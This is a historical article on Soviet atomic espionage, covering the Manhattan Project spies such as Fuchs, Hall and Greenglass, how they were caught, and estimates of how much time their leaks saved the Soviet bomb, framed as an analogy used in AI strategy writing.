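# Soviet atomic espionage as an analogy in early AI strategy writing

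## The atomic spies and what they passed to Moscow

In the 1940s, spies passed secret British, Canadian and American research on the atomic bomb to the Soviet Union. Most of them worked on the Manhattan Project, the wartime American programme that built the first atomic bombs with British and Canadian help. On 29 August 1949, four years after the first American test, the Soviet Union tested a copy of the American plutonium bomb.

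Writers on AI risk studied this history to learn whether such an important project can keep its secrets. The answer depends on what the spies could see from where they worked and why nobody stopped them. Toby Ord's *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (2022) presents the bomb as a reference case for people developing powerful new technologies, including AI. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* (2021) focuses on the spying.

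### Two fissile materials and two bombs

Atomic bombs work by fission. A neutron splits a heavy atomic nucleus, which releases energy and more neutrons, and those neutrons split more nuclei. Fissile material can sustain this chain reaction, and a critical mass is the smallest amount that will do so. A critical mass alone is not enough for a weapon, because it heats up, turns to gas and expands, which stops the reaction before it has consumed much of the fuel. To get a large explosion, the designer has to bring the material together fast and hold it together long enough.

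An atomic bomb can be made from either uranium-235 or plutonium-239. Uranium-235 is an isotope (a variant of an element with its own atomic weight) that makes up only 0.7 per cent of natural uranium. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which is chemically identical, so no chemical process will separate them. The plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, that separated them by other means took about 60 per cent of the Manhattan Project's budget. A nuclear reactor makes plutonium-239 out of uranium-238, and chemists can extract it because plutonium is a different element. Ord estimates that the uranium-235 route cost the United States about three times as much as the plutonium route and yielded fewer bombs.

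Plutonium was cheaper than uranium-235 but needed a more difficult bomb design. With uranium-235, the designers could use a gun, in which an explosive charge fires one piece of uranium down a barrel into another. Each piece is too small to be critical on its own, but joined they form a critical mass. The Hiroshima bomb was of this type. The method fails with plutonium because reactor plutonium always contains some plutonium-240, which is practically impossible to remove. The plutonium-240 starts the chain reaction before a gun can bring the pieces fully together, so the bomb fizzles.

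The answer was the implosion design, in which explosives surround a plutonium core and squeeze it from all sides. The critical mass falls with the square of the density, so doubling the density cuts the critical mass to a quarter, and a core that was safe before compression will explode. To squeeze the core evenly, the designers had to shape the charges into "lenses" that focus the blast inward. They also needed an initiator, a small device at the centre that supplies neutrons at the right instant. Ord doubts that the United States would have solved these problems in time without John von Neumann, Edward Teller and George Kistiakowsky. The United States tested the design in New Mexico in July 1945, in the Trinity test, and dropped a bomb of the same design on Nagasaki in August.

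### The size of the project and who knew what

From the discovery of fission to August 1945, the American programme spent $1.83 billion, or about $30 billion in 2016 dollars. It employed just over 125,000 people in June 1944, and Ord estimates that around 500,000 worked on it at some point. Los Alamos, the laboratory in New Mexico that designed the bombs, accounted for 4 per cent of the cost. That small share helps to explain what the spies could do, since they could pass on the solution to the implosion problem on paper but could not smuggle out a separation plant.

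The project's managers knew this and tried to give workers only the information they needed. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* summarises the historian Alex Wellerstein's account of the security system, which aimed to keep out enemy and allied spies, prevent the project's own scientists from understanding the whole project, and keep Congress from learning that it existed. The system worked fairly well against the scientists, Congress, the Germans and the Japanese, but it failed against the Soviet Union.

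Dividing up the knowledge limited what a spy in the wrong place could give away. Russell McNutt, an engineer in New York who worked on water-coolers for the Oak Ridge enrichment plant, passed on plant designs but refused his handlers' requests to move to Oak Ridge. A few theorists were harder to confine. The physicist Norman Dombey (2010), in *A review of Atomic the First War of Physics*, points out that very few people had detailed knowledge of critical-mass calculations, isotope separation and implosion together. Klaus Fuchs's work crossed these divisions, because he had worked on isotope separation in Britain and New York before he joined the Theoretical Division at Los Alamos.

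### Seven spies

Moscow first heard of Anglo-American talk of a bomb in September 1941, according to OSTI's *Espionage and the Manhattan Project*, a history by the US Department of Energy. The source was probably John Cairncross, private secretary to a British minister, although Cairncross denied it in 1993. Soviet intelligence gave the subject the codename Enormoz ("enormous") and pressed its officers in America to find sources. Most of the useful sources approached the Soviets themselves. They were usually people with communist convictions, and few spied for money. Fuchs, Theodore Hall and David Greenglass were all at Los Alamos at the same time, and none knew the others were spying.

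The spies' value to Moscow varied a great deal. Alan Nunn May, a British physicist on the reactor project in Canada, went to prison for ten years. Yet Dombey describes the uranium samples May handed over, roughly a milligram in all, as useful but hardly of major importance. Dombey also cites the historians Margaret Gowing and Lorna Arnold, who found that May had no contact with weapon information.

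George Koval may have mattered more. In *How Oppenheimer's atomic bomb secrets were really stolen by Soviet Russia*, Walton (2023) reports that Koval worked on initiators at a plant in Dayton, Ohio, and that after his death in 2006 the Russian defence ministry announced that the first Soviet bomb had used an initiator built to his specifications. The ministry's claim deserves some caution because it comes from the state that was honouring him.

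The most recently identified spy is Oscar Seborer, an army technician whom Klehr and Haynes (2019) named from FBI files in *Project SOLO and the Seborers*. Their evidence includes a note that a communist lawyer wrote for an FBI informant and then burned: "He handed over to them the formula for the 'A' bomb." The note is second-hand and too vague to establish what Seborer gave. Los Alamos National Laboratory still considers Fuchs by far the most damaging of its wartime spies.

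| Spy | Position | Motive | What he passed | When | Account |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| John Cairncross | Private secretary to a British minister | Ideology; one of the "Cambridge Five" | Summary of the MAUD report, the British study of whether a bomb was feasible | September 1941 | OSTI; Ord |
| Klaus Fuchs | Theoretical physicist in Britain, New York and Los Alamos, then at Harwell in England | Communism | British research, isotope separation, the implosion design | Late 1941 to early 1949; bomb data by April 1945 | OSTI; Dombey |
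| Theodore Hall | Physicist at Los Alamos | Communism; fear of an American monopoly | Report on Los Alamos and its staff, implosion, isotope separation | From autumn 1944 | Dombey; OSTI |
| Alan Nunn May | British physicist on the Canadian reactor project | Wish to help a wartime ally | Reactor research, small uranium samples | From February 1945 | OSTI; Dombey |
| David Greenglass | Army machinist at Los Alamos | Communism | Explosive lenses and initiator | Recruited November 1944; main details September 1945 | Ord |
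| George Koval | Radiation officer at Oak Ridge; later at Dayton | Soviet agent since before the war | Initiator | Probably 1945 | Ord; Walton |
| Oscar Seborer | Army technician at Oak Ridge and Los Alamos | Family ties to the Communist Party | Bomb information, content unclear | Between 1944 and 1946 | Klehr and Haynes |

Hall told the Soviets at the time that only their country could be trusted with such a weapon and that, since others would have it too, the Soviet Union should keep up with the work so that nobody could blackmail it at a peace conference. His statement is recorded in notes that Alexander Vassiliev, a former KGB officer, took by hand from KGB files between 1993 and 1996. The notes were published in English as *Yellow Notebook No.1 Translated* (2007). Greenglass gave a simpler explanation, saying, "I was young, stupid, and immature, but I was a good Communist." He passed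 his material through his wife Ruth to his brother-in-law Julius Rosenberg. Julius and Ethel Rosenberg, whom the United States executed in 1953, never worked on the Manhattan Project.

The spies passed about 10,000 pages to Moscow, enough to cover the layout of plants and machinery as well as ideas. Ord takes this figure from Richard Rhodes's history *Dark Sun* (1995), where it is one Soviet participant's estimate, and *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* takes it from *Spies* (2009) by John Earl Haynes, Harvey Klehr and Vassiliev. The figure is rough but believable, since Igor Kurchatov, the scientific head of the Soviet programme, recorded in 1944 that his most recent batch alone ran to about 3,000 pages.

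### Where the dates and names conflict

Ord's chronology of the leaks draws almost entirely on Rhodes. Rhodes's *Dark Sun* came out the same year the United States released the decrypted Soviet cables, and fourteen years before *Spies*, so some entries need correcting.

Ord dates Fuchs's very detailed account of the implosion bomb to October 1945, after the war. But on 10 April 1945 Moscow cabled its man in New York to praise information from Fuchs that included, in the translation Dombey prints, details of the "explosive method of actuating" the bomb. According to the Carnegie Corporation of New York's (1995) account of David Holloway's *Stalin and the Bomb*, Fuchs also told the Soviets that the Americans planned a test for 10 July 1945, which he must have done before that date. According to Crime Library's *Klaus Fuchs*, a popular account and a weaker source, he handed over the main elements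 of the design at a meeting in Santa Fe in June.

The October 1945 date probably marks when a finished plan reached Lavrenti Beria, who oversaw the Soviet bomb programme. Atomic Archive's *The Soviet Program Takes Root* says that Fuchs met his courier in September and that Beria received a detailed plan of the implosion bomb the following month. Fuchs had begun to leak how the bomb worked at least six months earlier, before anyone had tested it, which matters to any argument about how quickly a secret gets out.

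Hall also deserves more attention. According to *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*, Holloway's book and *Spies* agree that the Soviets received the implosion design twice, from two spies. Ord's chronology credits the detailed implosion material to Greenglass and Fuchs and omits Hall, but his separate list of spies says Hall gave a detailed description of the bomb in October 1944. That date fits Hall's first contact with the Soviets better than the delivery of a bomb design. The passage Dombey quotes from the cable of 12 November 1944 mentions only a report about the camp and the names of its key staff.

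In another entry, Ord names Fuchs, with a question mark, as the source in March 1943 of the news that a reactor could run on natural uranium and make plutonium for a bomb. He was right to be unsure, because he says elsewhere that the Soviets learned about plutonium from espionage in the United States, and the instructions for Fuchs's first meeting with a courier in New York start only in January 1944.

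Ord lists "Perseus" as an unknown physicist who passed 237 summaries of secret papers in spring 1943. But Klehr and Haynes write, "There was no Perseus." They trace the story to memoirs that KGB officers published in the early 1990s, and conclude that Soviet or Russian intelligence invented him to protect Hall, who was still alive and had not been publicly exposed. Someone else may well have sent Moscow the 237 summaries. A real source did have the codename Fogel, and later Pers. OSTI lists him as unidentified, but its history relies on books published before *Spies*, which uses Vassiliev's notes to identify him as McNutt, the engineer with the water-coolers.

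### The case of Klaus Fuchs

Fuchs was a German communist who fled to Britain in 1933 when the Nazis came to power. When war broke out, the British interned him as an enemy national, first on the Isle of Man and then in Canada. He came back in 1941, and Tube Alloys, the British bomb programme, recruited him for his ability as a physicist. Late that year, after Germany had invaded the Soviet Union, he approached Jürgen Kuczynski, an exiled German communist, and offered to tell the Russians about the work. MI5's *Klaus Fuchs* gives this chronology, but a catalogue entry at The National Archives, *Klaus Fuchs, atom spy*, dates the offer to 1942. Fuchs himself admitted spying from that year.

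Fuchs's first contact belonged to the GRU, Soviet military intelligence. From 1942 he regularly met another GRU agent, Ursula Beurton, in Banbury and gave her secret documents. Then he went to New York with a team of British scientists, and Harry Gold, an American industrial chemist, took over as his courier. For their first meeting, the Soviets arranged that Fuchs would stand outside a settlement house on Henry Street with a green book and a tennis ball, and that Gold would wear gloves and carry a third glove in his hand.

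In August 1944 Fuchs moved to Los Alamos, and the Soviets lost contact with him for a time. OSTI dates the break to early 1944, but Dombey cites a 15 June cable that still refers to a report from Fuchs. The Soviets found him again through his sister, Kristel Heineman, who more than once helped him contact Gold. At Los Alamos he worked under the physicist Hans Bethe and learned the theory of the bomb thoroughly, and he met Gold again in Santa Fe.

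Fuchs returned to Britain in 1946 and became head of theoretical physics at Harwell, the new atomic research establishment. MI5 reviewed his record for the post, including old allegations of communist activity, and found nothing incriminating. He continued spying intermittently until February or March 1949.

Fuchs was caught because the Soviets encoded their cables carelessly. American and British codebreakers had been working on the cables since 1943, in a project called Venona, and the Soviet mistakes let them read a large number. The cables used codenames, so investigators had to match the details to real people. They knew that a source called Rest, later Charles, had sent secrets from the Manhattan Project, and they narrowed the field to Fuchs and his colleague Rudolf Peierls. Peierls was in some ways the more obvious candidate, since he led the group on implosion dynamics and had a Russian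 wife. Dombey explains that two cables settled the question. According to one, Charles had flown to Chicago and telephoned his sister. Fuchs had made an official visit to Chicago in late 1944, while Peierls stayed at Los Alamos. The other cable described a report, MSN-12, as coming from Rest, and Fuchs was its author.

The decrypted Soviet cables could not be used in court against Fuchs, because a trial would have revealed that the West could read them. From July 1949 MI5 opened his letters and listened to his telephone calls but learned nothing, so it needed a confession. Fuchs's father had accepted a university post in communist East Germany, which gave William Skardon, a former Special Branch officer, an opening to talk to Fuchs. Skardon spent months winning his confidence and in December 1949 told him that MI5 knew he had been spying. Fuchs denied it, but he confessed in January 1950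 after Skardon let him believe that he might keep his job if he admitted everything.

The National Archives holds the statement that Fuchs dictated on 27 January 1950 (*Klaus Fuchs confesses*). He had at first meant only to tell the Russians that work on a bomb was under way, but they asked for more and he agreed. He called giving them the principle of the plutonium bomb "the worst I have done". On 1 March a court sentenced him to fourteen years in prison, the maximum. According to a summary of the MI5 files at The National Archives, his conviction rested solely on his confession. There was the same kind of evidence against Hall, but he admitted nothing when the FBI questioned him and went free.

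Fuchs said that the Soviets had a right to know about the bomb. Dick White, who later headed MI5, thought his motives "relatively speaking pure" and described him as a scientist angry that Britain and America were withholding information from an ally. Fuchs did accept some money from the KGB, and told his courier that he took it to prove his loyalty.

### Why nobody caught them in time

In February 1943, American security officers learned that Soviet agents were approaching physicists at the Radiation Laboratory in Berkeley. They put the physicists under surveillance and, where they could, drafted them into the army to post them away from sensitive work. In 1944 the project dismissed another Berkeley scientist and several employees of its Chicago laboratory. OSTI counts these actions as successes.

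The FBI and army intelligence shared responsibility for finding spies but were hostile to each other. Both agencies knew about Clarence Hiskey, a Manhattan Project chemist who was helping the Soviets, but he still got away with it, as Klehr and Haynes describe in *The Untold Story of the First U.S.-Based Nuclear Spy*.

General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, also feared that Congress would discover its enormous budget and cut it off, or would investigate its leaders after the war. When Congress later held hearings on the spying, Groves argued that his security staff had concentrated on leaks and indiscretions and had not tried to root out disloyalty. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* suggests that concern about politicians at home drew effort away from guarding against the Soviets. That is plausible, though Groves had an interest in saying afterward that disloyalty had never been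 his main target.

The shortage of talent was harder to fix. Ord cites an estimate that between 6,000 and 10,000 scientists worked on the project, and few others were available because radar and other war work needed them too. Many of the best physicists sympathised with the Soviet Union, and some had belonged to the Communist Party before the war. If the project had turned all of them away, it would have lost people it could not replace.

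Groves later blamed the British for clearing Fuchs. The Scientist's *The Fuchs Case* points out that the British had a Gestapo report and an agent's word that he was a communist. Walton, who has read the MI5 file, replies in effect that neither was reliable evidence. They can both be right, because the British did have a warning, but it came partly from the Gestapo and concerned a refugee from the Nazis, so an officer who needed physicists had an easy reason to discount it.

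The spies also found it easier to pass secrets to the Soviet Union because it was an ally until 1945, though Walton calls their appeal to the alliance misguided. Under Lend-Lease, the United States was openly sending the Soviets goods and industrial information. The Soviets called their espionage haul "Super Lend-Lease" and flew it out through the same airfield. They even asked officially for a kilogram of purified uranium, and the Americans sent them uranium they had deliberately left impure.

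OSTI concludes that it is very unlikely anyone could have prevented the penetration of the project, given the size of the Soviet network and the number of sympathisers. This seems right for Fuchs but is less obvious for Seborer, whose family included many communists. His superiors at a navy laboratory wanted to remove him as a security risk as soon as they looked into him in 1949.

Sources outside the project's security system exposed the spies. Igor Gouzenko, a cipher clerk who defected from the Soviet embassy in Ottawa, identified Nunn May. Venona exposed Fuchs and Hall, and Fuchs's confession led the FBI to Gold, who led them to Greenglass. The FBI learned about Seborer from an informant in 1955, when Seborer was already living in Moscow.

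### The test of 29 August 1949

Soviet leaders were slow to use their intelligence on the bomb. The Carnegie Corporation of New York notes that neither Stalin nor Beria grasped how much the bomb would matter, even after receiving Fuchs's report of the coming American test. The bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki changed their minds. Stalin told Kurchatov to ask for whatever he liked, and Kurchatov chose to follow the same route as the Manhattan Project.

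The Soviets copied the plutonium implosion bomb even though the gun-type uranium bomb was simpler. By the end of the war the United States and Britain controlled about 90 per cent of the world's high-grade uranium ore. The poorer ore left to the Soviets was good enough for making plutonium in a reactor, but separating enough uranium-235 from it would have been slower and more expensive. The Smyth Report, the official American account of August 1945, left out implosion, so the spies' material supplied important information that the report lacked. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* explains that having two sources also helped a good deal, because the Soviets feared that the FBI might be feeding them false designs, and the leaders of the programme had reason to think that Stalin would have them shot if the first test failed.

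The Soviet test succeeded 49 months after Trinity. OSTI describes the device as virtually identical in design to the one the Americans had exploded at Trinity. Historians still disagree about how much later the Soviet test would have come without the spies. At the time of the test, Fuchs was still running theoretical physics at Harwell, and Nunn May was the only one of the seven spies who had gone to prison.

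## How much time espionage saved the Soviet bomb programme

The time espionage saved is the gap between the date of the Soviet test and the date on which the Soviets would have tested a bomb without the spies, not the 49 months between Trinity and the Soviet test. Any argument from the atomic spies to the secrets of an AI project depends on how long this gap was. If it was ten years, theft can eliminate a lead, but if it was a few months, better security would have prolonged the American monopoly very little.

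### The estimates and their grounds

In *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), David Holloway wrote that, on the best estimates, the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without intelligence about the American one. The first Soviet test was in August 1949, so on these estimates espionage saved between 16 and 40 months. In the passage that *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* quotes, he points to the country's good schools of physics and radiochemistry, its competent engineers, and the considerable progress its physicists made between 1939 and 1941 in working out the conditions for an explosive chain reaction. Holloway thought the stolen material was useful because it reached people who could understand it. He did not calculate his dates step by step, and *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* calls them a subjective guess, though one by the scholar who has studied the Soviet programme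 most thoroughly in English.

Ord reports that Richard Rhodes reached an estimate of about two years by a different argument. The Soviets learned from spies in March 1943 that a reactor could make plutonium for a bomb. Without the spies, they would have learned it in August 1945, when the Americans published the Smyth Report. Rhodes counts most of that 29-month gap as time saved. Ord himself mentions a common estimate of one to two years and adds that nobody can know for sure. The Federation of American Scientists also gives about two years, citing only "some estimates".

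The official American figure was no larger. *Soviet Atomic Espionage* (1951), a study by the staff of Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, concluded that four men had advanced the Soviet programme by at least 18 months. They were Fuchs, Nunn May, Greenglass and Bruno Pontecorvo, an Italian-born physicist who had worked on the Canadian reactor project and disappeared behind the Iron Curtain in 1950. The staff reached their figure by imagining that the United States had known early in the war what the Soviets knew by the end of 1945. They judged that the American programme of 1951 would then have been at least 18 months further on.

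That judgement concerns a whole weapons programme, not the date of a first test. The staff also included Pontecorvo, though they had no evidence that he had passed on anything before he fled, and they did not include Hall. They added that the Soviets might have broken the American monopoly on their own.

Some estimates are much larger. A Los Alamos veteran, writing for the Hoover Institution about half a century after the war, thought that Fuchs and others had speeded up Soviet research "maybe by three years, maybe by twenty years". He argued that because Soviet scientists faced heavy punishment for failure, they could not try anything adventurous without information that it would probably work. This is a good reason to think that such reassurance mattered more to Soviet scientists than it would have to American ones. It doesn't explain a saving of twenty years, since everybody knew after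 August 1945 that the bomb worked.

### The decision to build a bomb

Soviet spies could have saved the bomb programme a lot of time early in the war, but they saved little because Moscow did little with the MAUD summary it received in 1941. The official Soviet nuclear programme, which began in 1939, became a much lower priority after the German invasion. According to Ord, it still had only about 20 scientists and 30 support staff in 1943. Holloway thought espionage would have played an even greater role if Soviet leaders had paid more attention to it during the war.

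The bombing of Hiroshima persuaded Stalin to begin an all-out effort to build a bomb, which the spies' reports had not done. Ord compares a government before August 1945 to a bidder in an auction where everybody pays their bid and only the winner gets the prize. A government that spent too little on a bomb would lose all its money and have no weapon, and nobody knew whether the price was within reach. The news that a bomb was feasible removed much of that risk. Michael Gordin, a Princeton historian who wrote *Red Cloud at Dawn* (2009), made a similar point in a talk at the Carnegie Council. He said that the Americans had not been sure until about 1943 that the problem was soluble, whereas the Soviets knew it was when they began their all-out effort in 1945. They did not need a spy to learn this, because the United States had shown it to the whole world.

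### The reactor

Stolen information helped most clearly with reactor design. A reactor that runs on natural uranium needs a moderator, a material such as graphite or heavy water that slows neutrons so that they split more nuclei. Soviet physicists had considered only an even mixture of uranium and moderator. In 1940 they worked out that such a mixture would need enriched uranium, which has more uranium-235 than natural uranium contains. Since they could not yet enrich uranium, reactors seemed out of reach.

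In March 1943 the Soviets learned from espionage that the British and Americans were working on reactors with natural uranium. This led them to consider designs in which the uranium was not mixed evenly with the moderator, and they almost immediately found the right one, a lattice of uranium lumps inside the moderator. The Germans had no such hint and did not try a lattice until February 1945. The Soviets also learned about plutonium then. An American group had openly published its discovery of neptunium, the element that decays into plutonium, in 1940, but the Soviets noticed the article only after the spies had shown them why it mattered.

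The 29-month lead in knowledge did not bring the bomb forward by 29 months, however, because the Soviets lacked the materials to build a reactor that could make plutonium. A graphite reactor needed about 50 tonnes of uranium, and in 1943 they had a couple of tonnes. A heavy-water reactor needed only one or two tonnes, but they had very little heavy water and no plant to make it. They began building heavy-water plants that year, and Kurchatov's small team could work on the theory in the meantime. Rhodes's estimate of two years therefore looks too high if it rests mainly on when Moscow heard about plutonium.

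### Uranium ore

Gordin calls uranium the bottleneck of the Soviet project. General Groves had set out to buy up the world's supply, mostly from the Belgian Congo, and Gordin puts his share at 97 per cent of all known uranium and about 90 per cent of the high-grade ore. The Soviets needed a lot of uranium. The American plutonium programme used about 500 tonnes of natural uranium to produce several bombs. A spy, probably the British diplomat Donald Maclean, told Moscow in early 1945 that the Allies were cornering the market, but espionage couldn't relieve the shortage of ore.

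As Germany collapsed, the Soviets raced the Americans to its stocks of uranium, and the Soviet army captured some of them. Kurchatov later said that this uranium brought forward the start of the first Soviet plutonium reactor by about a year. If he was right, it saved as much time as the lower estimates attribute to all the spies together. The spies may deserve some of the credit, because they had told the Soviets two years earlier that a reactor could use natural uranium, so the Soviets knew how valuable the stocks were.

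Afterwards the Soviets obtained uranium from East Germany and Czechoslovakia, and then from new deposits in Central Asia, where prisoners mined it. The New York Review of Books review of Holloway quotes his remark that "very few of these prisoners were set free". Uranium turned out to be fairly common in low-grade ores, not rare as Groves had assumed, so the Western monopoly could only delay the Soviets.

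### Making plutonium

The Soviets could learn what to build from stolen papers, but they then had to build an industry. In *The Cold War Atomic Intelligence Game, 1945–70*, Bukharin dates the start of construction at the first weapons laboratory and the first plants to 1946 and 1947. By late 1947 more than 20,000 prisoners were working at Ozersk, the plutonium site in the Urals, and about 10,000 at Sarov, where the laboratory was. In the United States, construction had taken about two thirds of both the money and the labour.

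The stolen papers could at least spare the Soviets some mistakes. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy pointed out that the Americans had built three plants for uranium-235, each using a different process, because they didn't know which would turn out best. Fuchs knew the most successful process well. But the first Soviet bomb used plutonium, and the known spies could tell the Soviets less about how to produce it. Nunn May understood some of the problems of the American plutonium plant at Hanford, while Fuchs's knowledge of production was mainly about uranium-235. The committee's staff suspected Pontecorvo partly because of this gap in what the Soviets would have learned from the others, but Soviet scientists may have filled it themselves. Gordin adds that the documents gave no scale, so the Soviets could not tell from them how large the factories had to be.

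According to Wikipedia, the production reactor started up in mid-1948, and the plant separated its first plutonium metal in mid-1949. The test followed on 29 August. The rest of the bomb must have been nearly ready when the plutonium arrived, so the plutonium set the date of the test. The stolen bomb design therefore saved time only if Soviet designers working without it would have finished later than the summer of 1949.

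### The bomb design and Gordin's objection

Without espionage, the Soviet Union would probably have tested its first bomb later than 1949. Gordin considers the spies' warning that plutonium needed implosion crucial. The Smyth Report contained nothing about this, so without the warning Soviet designers might well have planned a plutonium gun. They might then have discovered the problem only when they measured plutonium from their own reactors, which they did not have in quantity until 1948 or 1949. They would still have had to develop the explosive lenses and the initiator. If that had taken two years, they would have tested a bomb in 1950 or 1951, close to the early end of Holloway's range.

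This reconstruction is uncertain. The Soviets might have foreseen the problem, or encountered it earlier in small samples. The Americans had considered implosion before they knew they would need it, and Soviet designers might have done the same. But the reconstruction gives a physical reason for a saving of a year or two, which Holloway's general remarks about Soviet science do not.

In *Red Cloud at Dawn*, Gordin argues that it is an open question whether the Soviets gained any time from espionage, given how much work it took to use the intelligence, although they "surely saved much uncertainty". To guard against disinformation, Beria had his scientists check every piece several times and set up parallel laboratories for the purpose. He also had a separate group of German scientists in case the Soviet team failed. The documents were incomplete, often badly out of date, and in English. Only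 the heads of large laboratories and their deputies could read them, after signing a promise not to share the contents.

*Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* replies that checking a design is normally easier than inventing one. This seems right. The Soviets also did much of their checking while they were still waiting for plutonium, so although it took up scarce physicists' time, it need not have delayed the test. Gordin's objection is stronger for the reactor and the plutonium plant, where any time spent on checking would have delayed every later step.

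In his talk, Gordin also played down the contents of the design material, saying that Fuchs and Hall gave the Soviets only the basic idea of implosion, with no formulas, and left them to work out the rest. That is hard to reconcile with other accounts. The Carnegie Corporation of New York's account of Holloway's book refers to information about the bomb's components and "important dimensions", and the Joint Committee's staff wrote that Fuchs had sent "extensive quantitative data in written form". It would also be strange if the Soviets had produced a close copy of the American bomb from the basic idea alone.

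Kurchatov read the material as it came in and valued it. During the programme, he wrote to Mikhail Pervukhin, a party official, that it supplied "very important guidelines for our research". He had no reason to flatter the spies, though he was reporting to a government that had made an effort to obtain the papers.

### The Smyth Report and Soviet physics

The Soviets also had a public source, the Smyth Report, which the Americans released within a week of Hiroshima. Groves expected many of his scientists to leave after the war and talk, so he wanted a clear line between what they could and could not discuss. According to Gordin, the rule was that the report should contain only what a well-equipped laboratory could find out within one to two years. Even if the censors followed this rule perfectly, the report could save a country up to two years on some problems.

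Ord thinks the Smyth Report was of relatively little use to the Soviets, because they already had much of the information and mainly used the report to confirm it. Gordin considers it extremely important. Both can be right, since they are talking about different readers. Kurchatov had seen the spies' papers, but the thousands of engineers and workers in the new plants had not, and Beria would never have allowed it. These engineers and workers could read the Smyth Report, which the Soviets translated and distributed widely. In *Red Cloud at Dawn*, Gordin describes it as a checklist of problems and a primer in nuclear engineering for the people drafted into the project.

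The first edition of the Smyth Report contained a sentence about reactor poisoning, in which a by-product of fission absorbs neutrons and can shut the reactor down. The Americans had meant to leave this sentence out and removed it from the second edition. The Soviets compared the two editions sentence by sentence and inferred from the deletion that the problem was important.

Soviet physicists already knew a good deal. They correctly measured how well graphite slows neutrons and published the result in 1940, while the British and the Germans got the measurement wrong. They worked out for themselves that a uranium bomb would need fast neutrons, which the Americans did not realise until the British told them. In 1940 they guessed that the United States was working on a bomb, because the names of leading American physicists and chemists had stopped appearing in journals.

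Beria restricted the stolen papers so tightly that most Soviet physicists did not know how much the papers had helped their programme. Gordin says they were shocked when the extent of the spying came out in the late 1980s, because they had assumed that they had built the bomb on their own and that the stories of espionage were American propaganda.

### What the Americans expected

Americans were more likely to make the opposite mistake, partly because the test surprised them so much. In *How Long Until Armageddon?*, Gordin collects American forecasts from the years of the monopoly. The table includes one more, by Irving Langmuir, that he mentioned in his talk. The years in the last column follow from the forecasts.

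| Forecaster | When | Forecast | Year of the Soviet bomb |
|---|---|---|---|
| General Groves, to the War Department | September 1945 | 7 to 10 years at a normal peacetime pace | 1952–55 |
| General Groves, to the House of Representatives | October 1945 | 5 to 20 years | 1950–65 |
| General Groves, to the Senate | November 1945 | 15 to 20 years if done in secret, probably 20 | 1960–65 |
| Irving Langmuir, chemist | Autumn 1945 | 2½ years | 1948 |
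| Leo Szilard, physicist | October 1945 | Perhaps 6 years | 1951 |
| Senator Arthur Vandenberg | December 1945 | Perhaps 2 years | 1947 |
| Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz, physicists | 1946 | 5 years | 1951 |
| Arthur Compton, physicist | 1948 | At least 4 years; 1970 would not surprise him | 1952 or later |
| CIA | September 1948 | Mid-1950 at the earliest, probably mid-1953 | 1950–53 |

Groves's often-quoted figure of 20 years was the top of his range, and he arrived at it only in November 1945. Two months earlier he had allowed for ten years or less. The CIA considered mid-1953 the most probable date but did not rule out 1950. The *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project*, an American intelligence paper, gives the same two dates but calls the earlier one only "remotely possible". According to War on the Rocks, President Truman thought the Soviets would "never" match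 the American achievement.

Gordin noticed that people with more access to secrets tended to predict a later bomb. Groves knew that he controlled nearly all the known uranium, which was a good reason to expect a long delay, but he was not allowed to tell anyone. He also judged correctly that ore and heavy industry would hold the Soviets back more than physics. But he wrongly assumed normal conditions, when Stalin could use forced labour, strip factories from Eastern Europe and ignore the needs of civilians. Gordin writes that even the lower forecasts were too high. That is true of the forecasts of five or six years, but Langmuir and Vandenberg expected the bomb too soon.

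The forecasters also meant different things by "having a bomb". Some meant a first test, and others meant a stockpile or a weapon that could reach America. "Five years" was a popular answer in 1945 and was still popular in 1947 and 1949, so the predicted date moved from about 1950 to about 1954.

American intelligence had no agents inside the Soviet Union and was watching for the wrong kind of reactor. The CIA followed Soviet production of heavy water without knowing that the plutonium would come from a graphite reactor, according to the Wilson Center's *The CIA and the Soviet Heavy Water Project*. On 20 September 1949, three weeks after the Soviet test, analysts in the CIA's Office of Reports and Estimates again gave mid-1953 as the most probable date for the first Soviet bomb, according to the National Security Archive. Truman announced the Soviet explosion three days later. *How the CIA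 Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury 2005) records that the office closed in late 1950, after several investigations had condemned its work.

None of these forecasts explicitly allowed for espionage, and Groves, who knew more about it than anyone, seems not to have considered it. The forecasts are therefore a rough guide to what well-informed people expected of the Soviets working alone. Bethe and Seitz's answer, 1951, agrees with Holloway's. The agreement is partly luck, since Bethe and Seitz did not account for the ore monopoly, which slowed the Soviets down, or for how far Stalin would go to speed them up.

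### How the surprise became a story about spies

The Soviet bomb had come almost four years before the predicted date of mid-1953 and about 16 years sooner than Groves's estimate of 20 years, and people who had believed either prediction had to explain the gap. Fuchs confessed four months after Truman's announcement. According to Gordin, people then argued that Fuchs had given the Soviets the bomb, that the world was therefore less safe, and that there must be communists everywhere. Senator Joseph McCarthy made his speech about communists in the State Department in February 1950, the same month that Fuchs first appeared in court.

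Much of the error in the forecasts had causes other than spying, including the German uranium, the prison labour and the graphite reactor that the CIA had not noticed, so it is a mistake to attribute all of it to spies, as the argument does. The largest figure for the time saved, twenty years, is the same as Groves's longest forecast, which may not be a coincidence.

Officials encouraged the story even when their own estimates of the time saved were modest. The Joint Committee's study put the saving at 18 months, but also declared that Fuchs had done greater damage than any other spy "in the history of nations". Time's *Worse Than Murder* repeated that verdict under the heading "Worst Ever". The British were more careful. When a member of parliament asked the Prime Minister in June 1951 for a statement of what the Soviets had learned, he answered that this would be very difficult "because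 we cannot know", and that the government could only imagine what they knew (Hansard, 1951).

### One to two years

The evidence best supports a saving of one to two years, though anything from a few months to a little over three years is possible. A saving of only a few months would mean that Soviet designers would have thought of implosion early without the documents, or that checking the documents took nearly as much time as they saved. A saving of over three years would mean that the designers would have wasted years on a plutonium gun and then found implosion about as hard as Los Alamos did, with fewer outstanding people to work on it.

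If espionage saved ten years or more, then without it the Soviets would have been stuck on the design through most of the 1950s, despite having a working reactor, plutonium and proof that a solution existed. That is very hard to believe given their second test, on 24 September 1951, which had a yield of 38 kilotons, nearly twice that of the Nagasaki bomb. They had learned from copying the American design, so this test does not show exactly what they could have done alone. But within about two years of their first test, they had gone beyond anything Fuchs could have copied at Los Alamos in 1945.

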